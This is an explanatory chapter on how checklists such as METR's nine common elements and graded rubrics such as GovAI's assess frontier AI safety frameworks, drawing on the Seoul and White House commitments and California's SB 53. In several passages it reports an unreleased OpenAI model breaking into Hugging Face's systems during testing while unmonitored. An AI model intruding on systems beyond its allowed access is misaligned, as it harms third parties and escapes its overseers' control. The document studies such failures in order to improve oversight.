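# Element Checklists and Graded Quality Rubrics for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

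## Safety frameworks and what an assessor can ask of them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and control catastrophic risks from its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company decides how severe an outcome must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The frameworks mostly exclude everyday harms such as bad medical advice, so readers can infer little about those harms from a framework's grade.

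Safety frameworks date from 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that developers write "responsible scaling policies". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write frameworks. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

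METR expected from the start that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and legislators have since built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must supply one to the AI Office. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the Californian law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A vague sentence in a framework can now have legal consequences that it did not have in 2023.

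The documents also change often. Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026 and updated it again in May. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the text no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Both companies also have separate frameworks for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May to explain how its practices match Californian and European requirements. So an assessor has to state which document and version the assessment covers.

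### From threat model to halt

OpenAI's rules on cybersecurity, in the version of April 2025, are a convenient place to see how the parts connect.

A safety framework starts from a threat model, an account of the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI, for example, worries that a model able to run attacks from end to end would remove the bottlenecks attackers face today and upset the balance between attack and defence.

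The company uses its threat model to set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Both thresholds are defined by ability, although the aim is to control risk. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, treats ability as a proxy for risk and describes the choice between the two as an area of active research. How well the proxy works depends on the threat model, because the thresholds will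 not cover a route to harm that nobody at the company has thought of.

Evaluations are the tests that show whether a model has crossed a threshold. They have to bring out the model's full capabilities, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Most companies also say when they will run them (before deployment, during training, or afterwards). Even careful tests can be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026), explaining version 3.0 of its policy, reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

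Once a model crosses a threshold, the company must apply the corresponding safeguards. Security measures stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Other safeguards limit what users can do with the model, for instance through trained refusals, automatic filters and account monitoring. At its High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls during development and protections against misuse before release. At Critical, it requires safeguards throughout development, whether or not it plans a release, because a model that can break into hardened systems is dangerous even on the developer's own servers.

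If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops. OpenAI's instruction for a model at Critical is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Anthropic calls commitments of this kind "if-then" commitments. Without the halt, crossing a threshold would create an obligation with no consequence for missing it.

It is also the part that costs a company most. Anthropic's first policy contained a commitment to pause, and the company dropped it in February 2026, arguing that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the older text already had an escape clause in a footnote, which would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Many readers had taken the pause to be binding. (An assessor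 should read the footnotes.)

Companies also set governance rules for this chain, which determine who makes the decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### Why outsiders assess the documents

The developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's newer reporting arrangements as still largely the company "grading its own homework", and that description fits the field as a whole.

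*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), from the research organisation GovAI, gives four reasons for outsiders to judge these frameworks. Nobody yet knows how to keep the risks of future models acceptably low with high confidence, so early frameworks are bound to have serious shortcomings, which a reviewer may find before they lead to an accident. Companies like to look responsible, so a poor public grade can push them to improve, provided that people regard the grading as legitimate. Most people cannot judge a technical policy themselves and have little defence against "safety washing", in which a company presents its framework as better than it is. Regulators may also have to judge frameworks as part of their work, and the skill takes time to build. This last reason has become much less hypothetical since 2024, because governments in California and Europe have now written frameworks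 into their rules.

Stelling and colleagues add that comparing frameworks shows what is feasible. When one company commits to publishing detailed thresholds, its competitors find it harder to argue that doing so is premature. But Stelling and colleagues also warn that public pressure may lead a company to write strong commitments mainly for its reputation and then not keep them. How much an assessment helps depends on which property of a commitment it rewards.

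### Four questions about one commitment

An assessor can ask four different things about any commitment in a framework.

- Presence: does the framework contain the commitment at all?
- Specificity: how exactly has the company stated who will do what, when, and on what evidence?
- Adequacy: if the company carried the commitment out, would risk stay at an acceptable level?
- Adherence: does the company do what it wrote?

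Events in the summer of 2026 tested OpenAI's halt clause and showed how much the answers can differ. Anyone can find the clause in the framework's table of thresholds within a minute or two.

OpenAI's commitment to halt further development at the Critical threshold is only partly specific. OpenAI describes the threshold in some detail, though words like "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument. The terms of the halt are less precise. It lasts until the company has "specified" the safeguards, which could mean writing them down or having them in working order, and "further development" could cover all work on the model or only the training that makes it more capable.

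Even if OpenAI had closed all of those gaps, the clause could still be inadequate, because the halt applies only to models that the company has designated as Critical. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. The halt clause did not apply to that model either, since the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical was a different one, Astra. This evidence is only suggestive, because the break-in fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm and the clause was one of several protections.

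An assessor can also ask whether a company adheres to its framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It introduced stricter security controls and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold and that the safeguards were now sufficient for release. It said it had delayed "parts of" the model's development in the meantime. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

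It is unclear whether OpenAI halted further development, because the wording supports two readings. A reader who takes the phrase to mean all work on the model will say it did not. A reader who thinks the halt ends once the company has laid down the necessary controls can say that OpenAI did so on the day of the announcement and then held back whatever fell short of them. Weak specificity therefore makes adherence hard to check, even when the company publishes a fair amount about what it did.

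The most common source of weak specificity is discretionary language, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", that leaves the company free not to act. For example, a framework can include the sentence "We may consider pausing", but nothing the company does could violate it.

The four questions also require different evidence. An assessor can judge presence and specificity from the document alone. Judging adequacy requires outside knowledge about how attacks happen, how well the tests measure ability and how often the safeguards fail. Judging adherence requires evidence of what the developer has done. Some of that evidence is public. For example, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's properties and test results), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Much more of the evidence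 is in internal records that only an auditor with access could see.

A no to one question does not settle the others either. A company may have better safeguards than it describes, perhaps because its lawyers fear that detailed promises create liability, and an assessor who has only the document will then underrate it. Stelling and colleagues accept this risk in their own assessment. They argue that a framework exists partly to make the company accountable for such promises, so a practice it has not written down should not earn credit.

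### Checklists and rubrics

Outside assessors have mainly used two kinds of instrument, which differ in the questions they aim at and in their scales.

An element checklist records only whether a safety framework contains each element on a list, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment. METR's list of nine common elements is the standard example. Assessors can complete a checklist quickly, and two assessors using the same list on the same document should mostly agree.

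A graded rubric has assessors grade a framework on each criterion using ordered levels, such as A to F or 0 to 100%. A criterion is a quality, such as how credible it is that the framework would keep risk acceptably low. An indicator is a more concrete question that helps to grade a criterion. In the GovAI rubric, one indicator of credibility is whether clear causal pathways connect the framework's parts to acceptably low risk. Assessors use a graded rubric to judge a framework's specificity and, above all, its adequacy. This takes judgement, so competent people can disagree about the grade.

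Neither a checklist nor a rubric can establish from the published text alone whether a company follows its safety framework. An assessor can still use them to note or grade arrangements that make adherence more likely, such as an internal audit.

Real instruments mix checklists and graded rubrics. A yes-or-no item can require specificity. For example, the EU's code of practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company with thresholds too vague to measure would fail that item, even though it might pass a simple check for "capability thresholds". Stelling and colleagues score each criterion from 0 to 100%, but they base the score on a checklist of specific elements that the framework should contain. More detail raises the score, and discretionary language lowers it. They state that they assess whether commitments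 are present, not whether the processes behind them are well designed. They write that a company could score well for defining its capability thresholds while setting them too high to catch dangerous capabilities before deployment.

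## Checking whether the listed elements are present

To check for presence, the assessor lists the elements, decides what wording will count as presence, copies out the passage in the framework that qualifies, and counts. The counting is trivial. Most of the judgement goes into the first two steps, and a reader who sees only the final table usually cannot tell how the assessor made those choices.

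### From a list to a count

The first edition of METR's list, published in August 2024, described what the safety policies of the time had in common. Other lists consist of promises, like the one from the Seoul summit, or of legal duties, like those in California and the EU. A list's origin affects what a tick means. A list drawn from existing policies leaves out anything no company had thought of, so a framework that contains every listed element resembles its peers and may share their blind spots.

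The result can depend on how firm a company's wording must be. METR's evidence that xAI has capability thresholds is a sentence about thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR marks the element as present, as would any assessor who accepts a mention of thresholds, but one who requires a commitment to use them would mark it as absent. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gets credit for capability levels that it calls "illustrative" and a promise to develop detailed tests later. Judged on those passages alone, a stricter rule would cut the number of companies with thresholds from nine to seven. Both companies may have firmer passages elsewhere, since METR notes that they rely on quantitative benchmarks more than most. Either rule is defensible if the assessor chooses it before reading the frameworks and applies it to every company.

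Copying out the passage that supports each tick is slower than just ticking a box, but it lets readers dispute the tick and lets the assessor recheck it when the company revises the document. METR prints extracts from the policies under each element, many with page numbers. It helps to keep more than one passage. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, introduces its biological threshold vaguely, as the point at which a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". Another passage is much more concrete and describes a model that enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon. Both passages earn the same tick, but the first alone would be a poor basis for judging specificity later.

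Confirming that an element is absent takes more care, because companies use different names for the same thing. For instance, Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", and Microsoft rates each capability from low to critical. A keyword search will miss some of these, so the assessor has to read the whole document before marking an element "absent".

The assessor can then add up the ticks by element, to show common practice in the industry, or by company. Readers may use the company totals to rank companies, but that ranking would give a promise to update the document as much weight as a promise to halt development.

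### The eight Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 accepted eight numbered commitments, grouped under three outcomes. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025, to show how they had met these commitments. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives the full text.

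Under the first outcome, companies "effectively" identify, assess and manage risks. They will:

- I. Assess risks across a model's lifecycle. They do this before deployment in every case, and before and during training "as appropriate". The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the mitigations work.
- II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless "adequately mitigated". They check whether a model has breached a threshold and how close it is to doing so. They also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
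- III. Explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds, including "robust" security controls for the weights of unreleased models.
- IV. Set out "explicit" processes for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold. They continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme case they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- V. Keep investing in their ability to do all this, with processes to monitor the "adequacy" of their mitigations.

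The second outcome is accountability, and it has a single commitment:

- VI. Adhere to commitments I to V, which includes reviewing internal governance and assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources".

Under the third outcome, companies are "appropriately" transparent to outsiders. They will:

- VII. Publish information about how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They share further detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.
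- VIII. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the company's risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to it.

To run a presence check, an assessor turns each commitment into a yes-or-no question, which omits most of the quoted words. Commitment III becomes "Does the framework describe security controls for model weights?" A company that writes that only authorised staff can access the weights would pass, but the answer doesn't show whether its controls are robust, which depends on who is trying to steal the weights. It is even harder to check whether the resources in commitment VI are sufficient, because the assessor can only accept the company's word or ask to see the budget, which is not in the framework. No question covers the word "effectively", which applies to the whole of the first outcome.

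"As appropriate" and "if at all" instead lower the standard. A company that never tests its models during training may still be keeping commitment I if it considers such tests inappropriate. A company that involves no outsiders can satisfy commitment VIII by writing that it involves none. A checklist that ignores these qualifiers can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient, because it may mark a company down for lacking something the company never promised.

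Splitting a broad item into several narrow ones recovers some of the lost detail while keeping every answer to yes or no. Commitment II, for example, contains at least five things that an assessor can look for separately: the thresholds, a way to tell whether a model has breached them, monitoring of how close it is to doing so, an explanation of how the company chose them, and examples. These narrower checks still don't show whether a framework is adequate, since it could contain all five and set its thresholds too high.

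The simplest check is whether a company published a framework at all. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an addition of further organisations in February 2025. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gave the following record for the twenty signatories in December 2025:

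| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
| Published something else (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework, as had Magic and Nvidia from the later group. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately and does not include them in these twelve. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without writing a policy for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI. A more lenient assessor could have counted both and reported fourteen, so even this count depends on a rule about what qualifies. It also goes out of date whenever one of the eight remaining companies publishes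 a framework, so an assessor should check those eight again before repeating the count.

### METR's nine common elements

METR's list applies to the policy documents themselves. The December 2025 edition covers the same twelve policies and names the companies whose policies contain each element. The last column below is derived from those names.

| Element | What METR means by it | Policies with it (of 12) | Policies without it |
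|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of specific abilities that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Model weight security | Measures that keep unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access, and measures in the model, that prevent misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying if dangerous abilities appear before the mitigations are in place | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
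| Conditions for halting development | The same commitment for development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | An intention to test in ways that do not underestimate the model | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Concrete timelines for when and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | An intention to set up internal and external oversight | 12 | None |
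| Updating the policy | An intention to revise the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so | 12 | None |

The elements' definitions set different standards. A company must commit to a halt to meet one element and give concrete timelines for evaluations to meet another. For accountability and updating, an intention is enough, which may partly explain why every policy includes both. An intention is also enough for capability elicitation, yet this element has the lowest count. Five of the twelve companies had not stated even an intention to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. This gap is serious because thresholds and halts depend on those tests.

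By METR's count, two companies in the table have halting conditions but no capability thresholds: Nvidia for halting development, and Naver, the South Korean internet company, for halting deployment. A halt needs a trigger, which the two companies may define in another way (Nvidia's risk categories, for example, depend on a model's intended use and autonomy as well as its capabilities). But a checklist with a separate row for each element cannot show whether a halt is tied to a trigger. An assessor can add an item on whether the halting condition refers to a level that the framework defines.

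The same tick can also stand for very different content. Microsoft describes four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, based on how much the model helps and how skilled the user already is. Its "high" level includes a model that gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help with a known weapon. METR's table gives this the same tick as xAI's thresholds, for which METR quotes the sentence with "may utilize". The policies also differ in which risks they cover. Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, while Anthropic's policy covers weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that do AI research. Both get the tick for deployment mitigations. METR notes in its text that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophic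 ones, but its count does not include this difference.

METR set out to describe current practice, so none of this is a fault in its work. It assigns no grades, and anyone who reads the table as a set of marks is adding a judgement that METR did not make. METR says on its index page that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. It hopes that collecting the policies will lead to more comparison and criticism, and it links to an article by the Federation of American Scientists on the frameworks' shortcomings.

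The counts also cover the policies only as they stood for the December 2025 edition, which was still the newest in METR's list of publications in April 2026. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by June 2026 the index in METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.1. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in the meantime. Its tick for halting development is therefore based on a policy no longer in force, and an assessor would have to read the new version to decide whether the tick should stay.

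### Thresholds in two legal texts

Lawmakers and regulators also write lists of elements, and the wording of each item determines how much a company must write to satisfy it. The threshold items in California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice, both of which METR quotes, are an example.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" a series of subjects. One of these is defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer may use several tiers but does not have to. The EU code is more demanding. It requires a company to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it has identified, including at least one tier that has not yet been reached. The company must base the tiers on model capabilities and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk.

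Suppose a company wrote that a panel of experts decides case by case whether a model has become dangerous. The company could argue that this meets the Californian requirement because it describes an approach. The same statement would fail the European requirement, because nobody can measure a model against a judgment the panel has not yet made.

The rule about an unreached tier addresses a different weakness. Once a model has passed every threshold in a framework, the framework no longer specifies what should happen when the next model is more capable. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two cybersecurity thresholds, and Astra reached the higher one in 2026. An assessor who applied the European item to that framework would have to mark the item absent for Astra's cyber risks, although the same text would pass for a weaker model. The assessor would also need to check OpenAI's separate compliance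 document.

The Californian law sets weak requirements for what a framework must contain, but it goes further than a checklist because it also requires companies to follow their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. As California puts the law into practice, it still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. Its decision will matter elsewhere too, because New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that cover safety frameworks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

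Most of SB 53's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026 (JD Supra, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). The first public allegation that could have led to a fine came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so possibly the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance.

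The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed a limit of SB 53. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August the company, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

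California did act against OpenAI, but on other grounds. The state subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued it on 16 November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit seems to single out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). By early December 2026 there seems to have been no public case under SB 53, so no court has yet explained how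 much detail the threshold item requires.

The state's allegations concern adherence. OpenAI had a published framework throughout, and METR had found all nine elements in it.

### Looking for evidence of conduct

An assessor can also apply a checklist to what companies do, if there is public evidence of it. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in July 2024. They covered testing by people who try to make a model misbehave (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on society's greatest challenges.

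Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these eight commitments into thirty indicators, two to seven per commitment. They call the set a rubric, but every indicator has a yes-or-no answer, so it works as a checklist. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

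The researchers took the indicators' wording directly from the commitments, which was faithful to the source but left much of its vagueness, so they had to write more precise criteria for each indicator. For instance, a company counts as "empowering" its trust and safety team if it names such a team and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met these criteria. The item is scored yes or no, but deciding whether resources are "adequate" still requires a judgement of quality.

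The evidence came from the companies' reports, policies and technical documents, and from further searches with an AI tool. Only information that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 was accepted, which excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, since each company controls the evidence about itself. However, a company can score zero for something it does but has not written about.

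Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is lower than one might expect for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering at random, with about the same share of yeses as in the final scores, would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments and to uneven detail in the companies' documents. Checking a single framework is easier, but an assessor using a checklist may still need a second reader.

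The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. This could be because they behave better, or partly because they publish more about what they do, and scores based on public documents cannot distinguish between the two.

Model weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three indicators each, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for insider risks. (The results section of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right. Five companies with at most two points each would have no more than 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%. The 17% in the abstract fits the individual scores, and a reader can work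 this out only because the paper reports how the companies did.)

The eleven companies that scored zero may still protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have good reasons to keep security practices quiet, and point out that the commitment suits some signatories badly because they largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. For watermarking, a similar mismatch raised scores. The average was 92.2%, the highest of all, but many companies satisfied the commitment only because they made no audio or image models that could need a watermark. Among the eight that did make such models, the average was 83.9%. A third answer, "not applicable", would have kept these cases out of both averages.

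Other points were also easy to earn. All sixteen companies passed the item on joining a forum for sharing information, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues did not count membership as proof that a company shared information about risks there, and only seven companies earned the point for doing so. Meta passed the item on protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation. Yes-or-no items need a rule for such mixed cases, and the researchers had chosen a generous one, crediting a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it.

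Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the exact goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The Seoul commitments, made a year after the first White House ones, do this only in part. They call for a published framework, and anyone can check whether one exists, but they do not specify what would demonstrate "sufficient resources" or "robust" security.

### What presence checks do well

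Presence checks take little work. METR's whole table consists of 108 answers about twelve public documents. Checking conduct takes more work. Wang and colleagues had to review hundreds of documents, though they needed no access to the companies. An assessor can realistically repeat a check of this kind whenever a company revises its framework.

They are also fairly repeatable, especially when the assessor publishes the rule and the passages. Two people who disagree about xAI's thresholds can look at the words "may utilize" and see that they disagree about the rule rather than the document's contents, which they couldn't tell from a number alone.

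People without technical training can do much of the checking. A journalist or a legislator's assistant does not need to know any virology to see whether a company says when it will test its models. They would need help with some items, such as full capability elicitation, which is easy to miss for someone who does not know the term. A definition and a few sample passages would provide much of that help.

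Presence checks are most useful for finding missing elements. An absence is stronger evidence than a tick, which a single vague sentence can earn, provided the assessor has read the whole document. If a framework contains no condition for halting development, the company has made no such commitment in it, and no expert needs to judge how good the commitment is. The company can easily refute a mistaken finding by pointing to the passage. If there is no such passage, it can add one or explain why it will not. Six of the companies that signed in Seoul have not published a framework, so they would have to do that first.

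## Grading how well each part is done: the GovAI rubric

After an assessor finds an element in a safety framework, someone still has to judge its quality. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* for this purpose in September 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks and another thirteen companies had signalled that they would write one. The assessor grades a framework on seven criteria, each from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), using 21 indicators to decide the grades. Because each criterion gets its own grade, the results can show that a framework is strong in one respect and poor in another.

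The criteria fall into three groups. Credibility and robustness are about effectiveness, or whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment are about whether the company is likely to follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny are about whether outsiders could have good grounds for believing that the framework is effective or that the company will follow it. The rubric has no separate grade for whether an element is present. If a framework has no halting condition, for instance, that should lower its grade for credibility.

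### The seven criteria

Credibility is the closest of the seven to what this subject calls adequacy. The assessor judges how plausible it is that the framework, if followed, would keep risk at an acceptable level. The most telling indicator is whether clear causal pathways lead from the company's commitments to that result. The others are whether empirical evidence supports those pathways and whether experts find them convincing. (In a survey of experts, that last indicator is nearly the same thing as the grade.)

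A framework can be credible on paper and still fail when something unexpected happens, so robustness has its own grade. The assessor looks for safety margins, such as thresholds set well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and for redundancy, so that one failed safeguard does not leave the company unprotected. Stress tests and regular revisions also count. The Hugging Face break-in shows why robustness matters. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated it, and a robust framework would include some protection that still works when the company's estimate is wrong. Revisions need closer scrutiny than METR's item on updating requires. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, for example, removed its commitment to pause, and a grader would have to decide whether the revision made the policy stronger or weaker overall.

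Feasibility is whether the company can realistically keep its commitments, given how hard they are and the company's competence and available resources. A commitment can increase credibility while reducing feasibility. For example, a promise to stop development regardless of what competitors do makes it more believable that risk would stay low, but it is also very hard to keep, as Anthropic's reasons for dropping its own promise suggest. Grading the two criteria separately lets a reader see both effects.

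For compliance, the assessor asks how likely the company's people are to do what the framework requires. Someone should own each commitment and have an incentive to fulfil it. There should also be monitoring that would catch a lapse and oversight from people with the authority to respond. For empowerment, the assessor asks whether the staff who carry out the framework have enough resources and independence to do it properly. If a head of testing is willing to report a bad result but has only three days and too little computing power to look for one, the problem is empowerment rather than compliance. When judging independence, an assessor would have to weigh the fact that OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group.

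Specificity counts mostly toward the transparency criterion. A framework scores well on transparency if its commitments are clear, it covers what a reader needs to know, and the company gives its reasons. xAI's statement that it "may utilize" thresholds would lose marks for clarity, even though METR's checklist gives it a tick.

External scrutiny covers independent audits and review by outside experts. METR found that all twelve policies state an intention to set up accountability, so checking for that element no longer distinguishes one company from another. A grader can look at who the reviewers are, what they may see and what happens to their findings. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic and G42 had by then committed to commissioning independent reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks.

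### One threshold, ticked and then graded

Microsoft's "high" level covers a model that meaningfully helps someone with an ordinary science education make a known weapon. An assessor using METR's list ticks "capability thresholds" for this and moves on to the next element.

Under credibility, the threshold earns nothing simply for being there. The assessor has to trace how having it would prevent an attack, and look for evidence at each step:

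1. Missing know-how is what stops such people today, so a model that supplies it would raise the risk. Evidence could come from trials in which novices attempt relevant laboratory work with and without a model's help.
2. The company's tests would reveal the ability before release. Evidence would include signs that the testers had tried hard to bring out everything the model can do.
3. A positive result would oblige the company to add safeguards. The assessor can check this in the text of the framework.
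4. The safeguards would stop a determined user. Evidence could come from outsiders who had tried to get past them.

If any step fails, the threshold protects far less than it seems to. The second step is often the weak one. A precise threshold is of limited use when nobody can tell which side of it a model is on, and Anthropic could not tell from its biology tests whether the risk was high or low.

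Suppose two companies adopt Microsoft's wording. One also publishes its threat model, the results of a trial with novices and the success rate of people it paid to attack its safeguards. The other adds only that it will apply "appropriate mitigations" to any model at that level. Both pass the presence check because both include the same sentence. On this element, the first might deserve a B for credibility, or a C if the trial was inconclusive, while the second would probably get no higher than an E.

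The same threshold also affects the robustness grade, which depends partly on how far the threshold is from real danger, and the transparency grade, which depends partly on the company's explanation of why it chose that level.

### What separates an A from an F

Alaga and colleagues define the six tiers by how far a framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes. A framework earns an A if it satisfies the criterion fully, leaves almost nothing to improve, and reflects effort in proportion to the stakes. An F means it falls badly short on all three. The scale includes an E, which American school grades leave out, so a D on this rubric is third from the bottom.

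Because grades depend on the stakes, the same text can deserve different grades for different companies. A few paragraphs on security might be a reasonable effort from a start-up whose models lag well behind the best, but it would not be one from OpenAI, which in 2026 had a model that could break into hardened systems.

These three tests will sometimes give different grades. A company might spend heavily and do everything anyone knows how to do about loss of control, yet still be unable to show that the risk is acceptable. It would do well on effort and have little left to improve today, but it would not satisfy the criterion. An assessor who cares about safety should probably base the grade on the unsatisfied criterion, since trying hard does not in itself reduce the risk. One who wants to encourage companies might be more generous. Either way, the assessor should settle the rule before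 grading and publish it, because otherwise two graders may mean different things by a C.

### Survey, Delphi study or audit

Alaga and colleagues suggest three methods for assigning the seven grades. The method an assessor uses largely determines which of the grades they can give with any confidence.

| Method | Cost | Information | Criteria it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Lowest; many experts can grade separately and quickly | Public documents and what the experts already know | Credibility, robustness and transparency; a rough view of feasibility and external scrutiny |
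| Delphi study | Higher; the same experts work through several rounds | Much the same, plus one another's reasons | The same criteria, with better-argued grades |
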